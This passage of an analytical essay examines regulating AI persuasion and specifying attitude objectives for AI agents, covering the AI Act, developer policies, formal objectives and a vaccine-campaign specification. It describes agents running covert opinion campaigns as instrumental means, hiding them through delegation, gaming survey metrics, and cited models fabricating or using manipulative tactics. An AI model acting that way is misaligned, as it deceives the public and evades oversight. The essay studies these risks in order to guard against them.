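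OpenAI's rules address use more directly. On 29 October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now follows five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model may take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

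The Spec also has "red lines" that apply to every use of the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these unchanged from the earlier text. In that text, OpenAI (2025) rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. This red line comes closer than the other rules to forbidding mass manipulation regardless of harm, but it does not define manipulation.

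Anthropic divides the subject between two documents. One of them, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), governs the conduct of its Claude models. The constitution allows Claude to try to convince people with evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It treats influence that people would be upset to discover as a warning sign, which is a version of the publicity condition. The constitution covers general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

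A separate usage policy governs what customers may do. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* treats campaign material as legitimate and influence operations as prohibited. It defines influence operations as coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. The company tested two models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

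Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published standards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old, but Constantin reports that OpenAI still says its models do not fully reflect the Spec.

### The harm nobody can measure

The campaign described earlier moved 5,500 of a million voters and changed the winner. An AI system could run the same campaign using true but one-sided messages, with the sponsor's name on each.

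| Rule | What triggers it | Likely result for this campaign |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Allowed, unless a court counts the election result as significant harm |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | An intention to influence votes | Allowed, with extra duties from December 2027 |
| Code of Practice | A powerful model's potential for harmful manipulation | The model's developer must assess the risk, but the campaign can go ahead |
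| Google DeepMind's threshold | A model capable of causing severe harm | One small campaign would not trigger it |
| OpenAI's red line | Targeted or scaled manipulation | Depends on whether one-sided truths count as manipulation |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Deceptive political use, such as fake personas | Probably allowed, because the sponsor is open |

Some of these results are reasonable, since human campaigns do much the same. But they would hardly change if the sponsor were a government promoting itself to its own citizens. No voter has lost money or been injured, and most have not changed their minds.

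A harm threshold works well when harm falls on identifiable people. If a chatbot frightens one person into giving away £20,000, the victim can complain and a court can examine the conversation. If it misleads ten million people into paying £2 too much each, they lose £20 million in total, but no individual suffers significant harm. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues justify measuring small effects in their experiments by arguing that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. In an election, the loss isn't even a sum of individual losses, because everybody gets the same government.

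The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a court could decide that a distorted election harms the electorate. The Commission's preference for a narrow reading makes this less likely. There is also a good argument for a harm threshold. Without one, regulators could impose very large fines for an ordinary exaggeration in an advertisement, and politicians could use the law against their critics.

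Lowering the threshold would not help much, because an investigator would still have to prove the effect. If opinion is split about evenly, they would need around 130,000 people in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.55 percentage points. The average vaccine experiment had fewer than 2,000 participants in total. After an election, investigators usually have no control group.

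An objective is much easier to check than harm. If an operator tells a system to raise the government's approval rating, or rewards it for doing so, the instruction or reward function shows this before anyone receives a message. A rule about objectives can therefore apply even in cases where nobody could prove harm.

### Objectives to refuse whoever asks

An AI system should refuse to help anyone change an attitude that the public uses to control them. The obvious case is a government trying to raise its own popularity, which should be forbidden for the same reason as the ministry's promotion of trust in itself. An opposition party that attacks the government's record isn't protecting itself from public control, so the ordinary rules for campaigns should apply to it.

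Anthropic gives Claude questions for judging whether power is legitimate, including whether it remains subject to checks such as elections and a free press. A popularity campaign can leave these checks formally in place, but votes and news coverage then reflect opinions the campaign produced. The objective of increasing popularity therefore needs its own rule.

When a model is asked to improve public opinion of its developer, it matters less who makes the request. The developer built the model that does the persuading and benefits from the result, even if the request comes from a customer with innocent reasons.

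Public support for AI oversight belongs in this group too, because the public would be overseeing AI systems and their developers. Campaigns that increase support should not be exempt, because a developer could promote the kind of oversight that suits it, such as licences that smaller rivals can't afford. OpenAI's red lines include the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and people have less of that control if an AI system produced the opinions that guide it.

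Election outcomes are a harder case. Winning is a respectable goal for people, and parties already test their advertisements, so it seems odd to forbid software from pursuing the same goal. But a system told to maximise a candidate's lead can also do so by discouraging the other side's supporters from voting, which may be easier than convincing them. Human campaigners face the same temptation, but they risk prosecution and their reputations, and some will refuse. A mistake is also hard to reverse, because an election can't normally be repeated after someone discovers what the system did.

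If AI systems refused this objective, a party could still use a model to draft a leaflet or summarise a rival's manifesto, and campaign staff could still test several leaflets and choose one they are willing to defend. None of these uses makes the system's success depend on the result. This is the most debatable of the refusals, because the distinction will be unclear if staff approve a thousand variants without reading them, and a party could reasonably complain that its rivals are cheating.

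A system should also refuse any campaign that works only if people don't know about it, such as one that uses fake residents, a chatbot that slips one side of an argument into household advice, or a "neutral" information service with an undisclosed sponsor. This rule doesn't forbid all secrecy. A dissident may write under an obvious pen name, and researchers who need to hide what an experiment is about may do so as long as participants agree to take part and learn the truth afterwards.

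### Would a complete ban be better?

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tried something close to a ban. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version of the Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In 2024 Anthropic prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue. An earlier wording of the policy also covered campaigns "to sway public opinion on specific legislation or policies", a description that fits many attitude objectives.

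The best argument for a complete ban is that it requires little judgement. Anthropic's constitution lists the advantages of clear rules: people know in advance what to expect, violations are easier to spot, and it is harder to talk a model out of following the rules. These advantages matter when the operator is the one who wants an exception, since a health ministry, for example, will always think its own aim is good enough. Rules about tactics are also unreliable, as Wei and colleagues found with their prosecutor models, whereas a ban deals with the cause by removing the reward for persuasion.

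A ban would also spare developers from deciding which causes deserve help, which is an advantage for a company whose customers disagree about politics.

A literal ban on attitude objectives covers far too much. Population attitudes include beliefs, so a system rewarded for raising the share of people who know the symptoms of a stroke has an attitude objective. So does an AI tutor whose success depends on a class's test scores. Hardly anyone would want to forbid these, but exempting them requires somebody to judge which beliefs count as knowledge.

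The ban would also affect some good causes more than others. A charity that fights the stigma of mental illness is trying to change an attitude, and survey answers may be its only sign of progress. A charity that raises money can reward its system for donations instead, which the ban would allow. Commercial operators could make the same switch, to clicks or sales. The ban might therefore lead operators to replace targets that at least refer to people's opinions with targets that ignore them.

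A ban would stop a law-abiding health authority but not a foreign influence operation, which could ignore it and run a freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed. This argument against a ban is strong but easy to overstate. Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories simply by telling a chatbot to argue against them. An authority could do this openly without rewarding the system for any change in belief. Under a ban, it would lose the ability to find out automatically which reply works best, which matters most when a false rumour is spreading fast.

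OpenAI made a broader argument against refusals in March 2026. It wants models to follow a chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Training models to obey only instructions the company considers good for society would give it a lot of influence over everyone else's projects. A ban on attitude objectives is less vulnerable to this objection than a ban on particular opinions, because it applies to all sides. But it would still let one company decide how charities and political parties may campaign.

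Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the company's blanket political prohibitions with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses from 15 September 2025, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* explains. This shows that a developer preferred the narrower rule, but not that it protects the public better.

The better policy seems to be to forbid a short list of objectives outright and permit others conditionally. The list covers cases where the operator's interest in the result is most dangerous or where secrecy prevents outside correction. For other objectives, such as raising willingness to be vaccinated, the system should refuse until the operator has shown that it meets the conditions. This keeps much of the clarity of a ban without forbidding campaigns about strokes or stigma. It leaves more to judgement, so a regulator with few staff might sensibly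 start with a broader ban on political topics and relax it later.

### When changing opinion is only a means

Forbidding an objective does not prevent an agent from adopting it as a means to another objective. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get planning permission for a wind farm as cheaply as possible. The council currently has a 40% chance of approving it, because residents are worried about noise. Moving the turbines further from the houses would raise the chance to 70% and cost £2 million. A campaign to change residents' minds would also raise it to 70%, for £50,000. An agent that considers only the chance of approval and the cost will choose the campaign.

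Nobody gave this agent an attitude objective, so a ban on such objectives would not apply. Its campaign might consist of honest noise measurements and a public meeting, or of enthusiastic letters to the local paper from invented residents, and its instructions don't distinguish between the two. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to earn good ratings are a simpler example of the same problem.

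The AI Act partly covers this case because it can apply to manipulation that no person intended. But a resident who wrongly stops worrying about turbine noise has probably not suffered significant harm, so this case probably falls below the Act's harm threshold too.

Mowshowitz reports a more useful idea in the revised Model Spec, a new note that the model should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. For this to help, a developer would have to prohibit the conduct as well as the goal, forbidding covert opinion campaigns even when changing opinion is not the final aim.

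Rules about side effects are a weaker safeguard. OpenAI has downgraded its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from one that nobody can override to a default that users can explicitly change. The shift in residents' opinion also isn't a side effect, because the agent's plan depends on it. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of another rule in the Spec, which requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. He thinks the rule should cover all effects.

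A ban on persuasion as a means to other goals could easily become too broad, since an agent that asks a supplier for a discount is also trying to change someone's mind. It helps to distinguish the person making a decision from the public whose views that person is supposed to consider. For example, an agent seeking approval for a company's wind farm may argue for it in the planning application, where councillors know who is speaking and can question the evidence. Before the agent tries to influence residents as well, a named person at the company should approve the campaign, and the residents should know who is behind it.

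Delegation makes such a plan hard to see. The agent could ask one assistant to draft letters about wind power, another to test which version readers prefer and a third to find the addresses of undecided residents. Each request looks harmless, so someone who reviewed the tasks separately would not see that they were parts of a campaign.

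## How can a permitted attitude objective be specified for an AI agent?

After a developer agrees to let a health authority use an attitude objective, someone must still specify it. With the same data and budget, an agent may explain a vaccine or exaggerate its benefits, depending on what it is rewarded for.

### Four designs

As before, *m* is a message, *M* is everything the agent is able to send, and *Yᵢ(m)* is 1 if person *i* supports vaccination after receiving *m* and 0 otherwise. Let *bᵢⱼ(m)* be what that person then believes about fact *j*, such as the vaccine's effectiveness, and *eⱼ* the figure that the evidence supports. The average error in people's beliefs is:

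$$E(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\bigl(b_{ij}(m)-e_j\bigr)^2$$

Squaring the errors makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones.

The simplest design is to *maximise support*, which is the objective that most campaigns already have:

$$\max_{m \in M}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(m)$$

An operator can also *maximise support under constraints*, for example by setting a limit *c* on the error:

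$$\max_{m \in M}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E(m)\le c$$

The constraint may apply to tactics instead. Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as shifting belief as far as possible while keeping a score for acceptable tactics above a minimum.

Another option is to *minimise the gap between beliefs and the evidence*, so that support drops out of the reward altogether:

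$$\min_{m \in M}\; E(m)$$

Finally, the agent can *inform without any reward for change*:

$$\max_{m \in M}\; Q(m)$$

Here *Q(m)* is reviewers' rating of how accurate, complete and clear the message is. Neither *Y* nor *b* appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing when readers change their minds.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the evidence shows that an unvaccinated person has a 5% risk of catching a disease this winter and a vaccine prevents 60% of cases. The agent can stay silent or send one of three messages. For simplicity, assume everyone holds the average belief.

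| Message | Believed effectiveness | Believed risk | Support | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 3% | 55% | 15² + 2² = 229 |
| Balanced | 58% | 6% | 62% | 2² + 1² = 5 |
| Exaggerated | 85% | 5% | 70% | 25² + 0² = 625 |
| Frightening | 60% | 35% | 66% | 0² + 30² = 900 |

An agent that maximises support sends the exaggerated message. An agent that minimises the gap sends the balanced message, and would send nothing if it could choose only between silence and the distorting messages. Reviewers who rate the messages for accuracy and completeness should also prefer the balanced one, and they don't need a survey.

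The result depends on which beliefs the survey covers. If it had covered only effectiveness, the squared errors would have been 225, 4, 625 and 0, and the agent would have sent the frightening message. People would then have known exactly how well the vaccine works but believed the disease was seven times as common as it is.

It also depends on how the operator combines the errors. The vaccine's real benefit is 60% of 5%, or 3 percentage points less risk. People who hear nothing believe the benefit is 1.35 points, and people who hear the exaggerated message believe it is 4.25. On this measure, exaggeration leaves people closer to the truth than silence does. An operator who scored only the overall benefit would therefore tolerate a false belief about effectiveness if it produced a roughly correct total.

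The agent's score has to start from each person's error, because the average belief can be accurate even when individual beliefs are not. Suppose the vaccine is 60% effective. If half the public thinks it is 20% effective and the other half thinks it is 100% effective, the average belief is correct, but everyone is wrong by 40 percentage points.

### How much do constraints help?

Suppose the operator lets the agent maximise support as long as people end up no worse informed than if they had heard nothing, so their error can be at most 229. Of the three messages in the table, only the balanced one meets this condition.

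Suppose the agent could also send a milder exaggeration that leaves people believing the vaccine is 74% effective and the risk is 5%, with 67% support. The error is 14², or 196, so the agent is allowed to send this message, and it will do so because the message wins more support than the balanced one. An agent that maximises support under a limit on error tends to use all the error the limit allows.

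A penalty has a similar weakness, because the preferred message depends on the size of the penalty. If the operator subtracts 0.02 points of support for each unit of squared error, the milder exaggeration scores higher than the balanced message, by 63.08 to 61.9. At 0.03 points, the balanced message scores higher, by 61.85 to 61.12. The operator has to decide how much misunderstanding a point of support is worth, and a health ministry would probably not want to defend that decision in public.

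Constraining tactics has had some success. In the courtroom experiments, Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and good conduct by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a little training on clean examples and a penalty for misaligned strategies. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably improve their conduct.

But ruling out some tactics can make others more common. *CogManip* (2026) tested how the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to influence users under different instructions. When the instructions included a goal, such as steering the user towards a particular option, the model turned to emotional tactics that weaken resistance. When told to behave well, it used the most harmful tactics less often and milder tactics, such as obfuscation, more often.

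A health authority may still have good reason to make people more willing to take a vaccine that protects others. If so, it should set a small fixed limit on the error allowed for each belief and each group, and expect the agent to reach that limit.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Tastes and political values have no correct figure *eⱼ*, so an operator can't reward accuracy about them. One alternative is to limit how far the agent shifts people's attitudes from what they would have been without it.

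Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out a version of this for recommenders:

1. Train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.
2. Choose some "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designer trusts. The researchers used two. One is no change at all, and the other is the change that would occur if users saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for life without the recommender.
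3. Reward the recommender for items that suit the user's current preferences and would also have suited both safe versions of the user.

The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\Bigr]$$

Here *π* is the recommender's strategy, and *r̂ₜ(u)* is the value of the item the user picked at time *t*, judged by preferences *u*. These can be the user's current preferences (*uₜ*), their initial preferences (*u₀*) or the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The weights *ν₁* and *ν₂* set how much the last two, the safe versions, count. A recommender that makes a user's preferences extreme and easy to satisfy scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

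| Average score over 1,000 simulated sessions | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Judged by preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Engagement fell by about 30%. The sum more than doubled, but the researchers had trained the penalised recommender to raise it, so the increase shows that the method works as intended, not that users would be better off. The method also worked when the recommender trained on an estimated model of the users instead of the true one. In that case, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

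Carroll and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They simulated the users and chose a setting where manipulation was advantageous. A real platform would have to make assumptions about how preferences lead to choices, and the penalty also applies to good changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

That last problem is serious for factual beliefs. In the vaccine example, the squared distance from what people would believe if the agent stayed silent is 178 for the balanced message, 1,249 for the frightening one and 1,604 for the exaggerated one. The penalty would discourage the two distorting messages most, but it would also discourage the agent from correcting anyone's mistake. A penalty on change therefore suits tastes and values, but for factual beliefs it is better to measure distance from what the evidence supports.

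### Removing the incentive to work through attitudes

Some agents change attitudes only as a means to something else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers a general method for such cases. In it, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, and they suggest a person's political beliefs as a possible example.

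The agent then chooses the action *a* that maximises:

$$U\bigl(a,\; Z_{\bar a}\bigr)$$

*U* is the agent's reward and *Z* is the delicate part of the world. *Z* with the subscript *ā* is the course *Z* would have taken if the agent had chosen a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent's calculation leaves out anything the agent could gain by changing *Z*. A designer can estimate that course by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how opinion normally moves, or holding opinion fixed at its current value in the calculation.

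If the agent that wants planning permission for a wind farm must calculate the council's decision as though residents' opinions had not changed, it will see no benefit in a £50,000 opinion campaign, because the calculated chance of approval stays at 40%. But it will also see no benefit in moving the turbines further away, because that too works by making residents less worried. The designer would have to hold fixed how much noise residents will accept, while letting the noise they expect depend on where the turbines actually are. Separating the two in a model of real people would be hard.

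The method cannot repair an attitude objective itself. If the reward *is* the attitude, holding the attitude fixed makes every message worth the same.

The method also removes only the incentive to change people, so the agent may still change them unintentionally. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safe only when the delicate thing it protects is "stable", meaning unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. In their simulated recommender, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is also hard to apply beyond a single step, because experiments alone can't identify the effects that the formula needs, and the designer has to rely on a simulation or on strong assumptions.

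### Whose preferences count?

Limits on attitude change all compare people with an earlier or imagined version of themselves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version's preferences should take priority.

Suppose an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently rates each showing at −100, but after converting he would rate it at +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's attitude at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any system that maximizes this total and plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him.

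They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Justifies any change that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock people into old views |
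| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, as long as the system does not affect how they develop | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still change people, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
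| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold, none of which may judge the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

None of the eight is satisfactory in general. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between a system that rarely acts and one that depends on contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They point out that people help one another without having solved this problem.

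The difficulty also arises for populations. In the earlier example, a system raises support for a policy from 40% to 60%. If a government then adopts the policy, it goes against the majority's initial view but follows the majority's final view.

Later work has added to this without settling it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they do so. One limit is a budget for the total change a system may cause relative to a baseline, with a cap on the rate of change. The baseline depends on the setting, so for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. They leave open how large the budget should be and how to measure the change. They also warn that using a world without the system as the baseline can protect preferences shaped by addiction or discrimination. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*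 (2026) examines alignment across a population rather than with a single user, including how social networks and differences between people affect it as norms change.

Kanwal and Tran also propose that a system must not, on average, increase the error in any factual belief that shapes people's preferences. This rules out the exaggerated and frightening messages in the vaccine example, because each makes one of the two beliefs less accurate. But it allows the milder exaggeration, and it allows more exaggeration the worse informed people are. People who start at 45% are already wrong by 15 points, so the agent may push them as high as 75%. If they had started at 20%, it could have pushed them to 100%.

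### Raising the score without changing minds

Every objective that relies on a survey gives the agent a reason to influence the survey. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people consider a vaccine safe. An aggressive message changes nobody's mind but annoys 100 of the doubters into ignoring the questionnaire. The score rises from 50% to 55.6% (500 of 900). That gain is about ten times the average effect of the real vaccine campaigns.

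| What raises the score | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A leading question | "Do you agree that this thoroughly tested vaccine is safe?" | An outside body fixes the wording and order in advance, and half the sample gets a different wording |
| Selective respondents | The agent surveys people who finish a conversation and misses those who leave | The surveyor draws the sample before the campaign starts and reports how many people in each group did not answer |
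| Pressure to give the expected answer | The chatbot that argued for the vaccine asks whether the user now agrees | A separate organisation asks later, anonymously and without mentioning the campaign |
| Reciting a figure | The agent repeats "60%" until people remember it | The survey asks people to use the figure |

For the last check, the surveyor could ask how many of 1,000 vaccinated people would catch the disease. The correct answer is 20, compared with 50 of 1,000 unvaccinated people. Someone who remembers "60%" and answers 600 has not understood the figure.

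A randomised control group solves part of the problem. If both groups answer the same leading question, the wording raises both averages, and its effect mostly cancels out when the groups are compared. The control group doesn't help when the message itself makes some people drop out or reveals which answer the sponsor wants. Kanwal and Tran emphasise that even a neutral survey may create some of the attitudes it records.

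Asking simulated people is a cheap but unreliable substitute for an independent survey. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) found that language models with ordinary prompts do not reproduce how people's beliefs change over a conversation. Simulated audiences may help weed out bad drafts, but a good score from them does not show that any person learned anything.

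The other is to ask users how helpful the agent was. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger than people whose chatbot argued against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also felt they had learned more.

An agent that only informs has no survey score to inflate, but it may learn to please whoever rates its messages, especially if the rater is another AI model. It can also get top ratings for a leaflet that nobody understands, so the operator should still test what readers learn. But if staff then keep whichever leaflet wins the most support, they bring back the incentive to increase support that the design removed.

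### Who decides what the evidence says?

An accuracy objective is only as reliable as its reference figures. Suppose the health ministry wrongly insists that the vaccine is 85% effective. Measured against that figure, the exaggerated message has an error of 0 and the balanced one an error of 730, so the agent would spread the ministry's mistake.

The sponsor should not set the figures in an attitude objective. Official positions are also a weak basis for them, because they can change without new evidence. A better choice is a panel appointed by several independent bodies, whose members the sponsor can't dismiss during the campaign. The panel should publish its sources, reasoning and any dissent, and invite critics to submit evidence.

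It should also give ranges. If the panel puts effectiveness at 50–70% and the risk at 3–8%, the agent can count any belief inside the range as correct and measure errors from the nearest edge. The errors in the example become 25 for silence, 0 for the balanced message, 225 for the exaggerated one and 729 for the frightening one, so the order of the four options stays the same. An agent that minimises error gains nothing by pushing everyone towards 70%, as an agent that maximised support would.

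Sometimes events can replace the panel. Before winter, a survey can ask people how likely an unvaccinated person is to catch the disease. Afterwards, the operator can compare the answers with the number of cases. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score for forecasts, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). If the true risk is 5%, the expected score for someone who answers *p* is:

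$$0.05\,(1-p)^2+0.95\,p^2=(p-0.05)^2+0.0475$$

The 0.0475 comes from chance, so nobody can reduce it. The rest is smallest when *p* is exactly 5%, so the agent does best when people believe the truth, whatever the ministry says. The drawback is that the result arrives after people have decided whether to get vaccinated.

If the panel can't agree on a useful range, the operator should drop the accuracy objective and only inform people, including about the panel's disagreement. The same applies to questions of value, where no panel has the authority to set a correct answer.

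### A model specification

The following specification is for a vaccine campaign like the one in the example. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a real specification must also cover side effects.

1. **Objective.** The agent minimises the error in individual people's beliefs about the vaccine's effectiveness, its serious side effects and the risk of disease. Support, willingness and vaccination rates do not enter its reward. Informed refusal counts as a success.

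2. **Permitted claims.** The agent uses only statements from a register that the evidence panel has approved. Each entry gives absolute numbers, a source and a date. The agent may rephrase an entry but not add facts, and any message that mentions a benefit also mentions the main drawbacks. Software checks every claim, much as Costello and colleagues did for 95,707 statements, and people check a random sample for misleading overall impressions. (An instruction to be truthful weakens misleading arguments without eliminating them.) The operator does not use a model that somebody has trained to persuade. When Wei and colleagues trained models to win trials, the models also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

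3. **Disclosure.** Klenk points out that an influence can hide its intended outcome, its psychological mechanism or the fact that an AI system produced it. Every message therefore names the sponsor, explains what the campaign wants people to know and identifies the writer as an AI system. A link leads to a plain description of how the agent chooses its messages.

4. **Subgroup checks.** Before the launch, doctors and patients' groups list people for whom the correct answer differs, such as those with a severe allergy to an ingredient. The operator surveys each group separately. Detecting a 10-point change in a yes-or-no answer takes about 390 people with the message and 390 without it. If one person in ten belongs to the group, a random sample would need ten times as many, so the surveyor should recruit extra members of small groups.

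5. **Stopping rule.** The campaign has a fixed end date, and it ends sooner if the average error falls below a level set in advance. It pauses at once if the panel changes a figure, if a false claim reaches the public or if any group's error appears to rise. Expansion requires a second experiment that confirms the first. Athey and colleagues found that only 27 of the 819 vaccine experiments passed a statistical procedure designed to keep false positives to about one in ten. The asymmetry is deliberate, because pausing a good campaign by mistake costs a few days, while expanding a bad one misleads many more people.

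6. **Human approval.** A named official approves the objective, the survey, the audiences and each new type of message. The agent can't change any of these itself or pass the work to another agent that is free to do so. The official sees whole campaigns, not only separate tasks, and can stop the agent at any time.

7. **Public log.** The operator publishes every version of every message, how many people in each group received it, and all the results, including failures. It removes personal details first. Outside researchers can examine a sample of private conversations under confidentiality rules. If the operator finds an error, it sends a correction to everyone who received the message.

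8. **Independent audit.** Auditors measure how often the agent uses manipulative tactics separately from how far it changes beliefs and behaviour, as Akbulut and colleagues do. An agent that manipulates people without success still fails the audit.

Some of these requirements conflict. A detailed log helps critics, but hostile campaigners can also use it to learn which messages work on whom. Approving each type of message slows the agent's response to a spreading false rumour. The operator can prepare by having the panel approve answers to likely rumours in advance.

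The surveys and the panel would cost little compared with a large national campaign's advertising budget, but a small charity may not be able to afford them. It can use the inform-only design instead. It would still need approved claims, disclosure, a responsible person and a public log, but it could test its leaflet on a few dozen readers rather than measure a whole population's beliefs.
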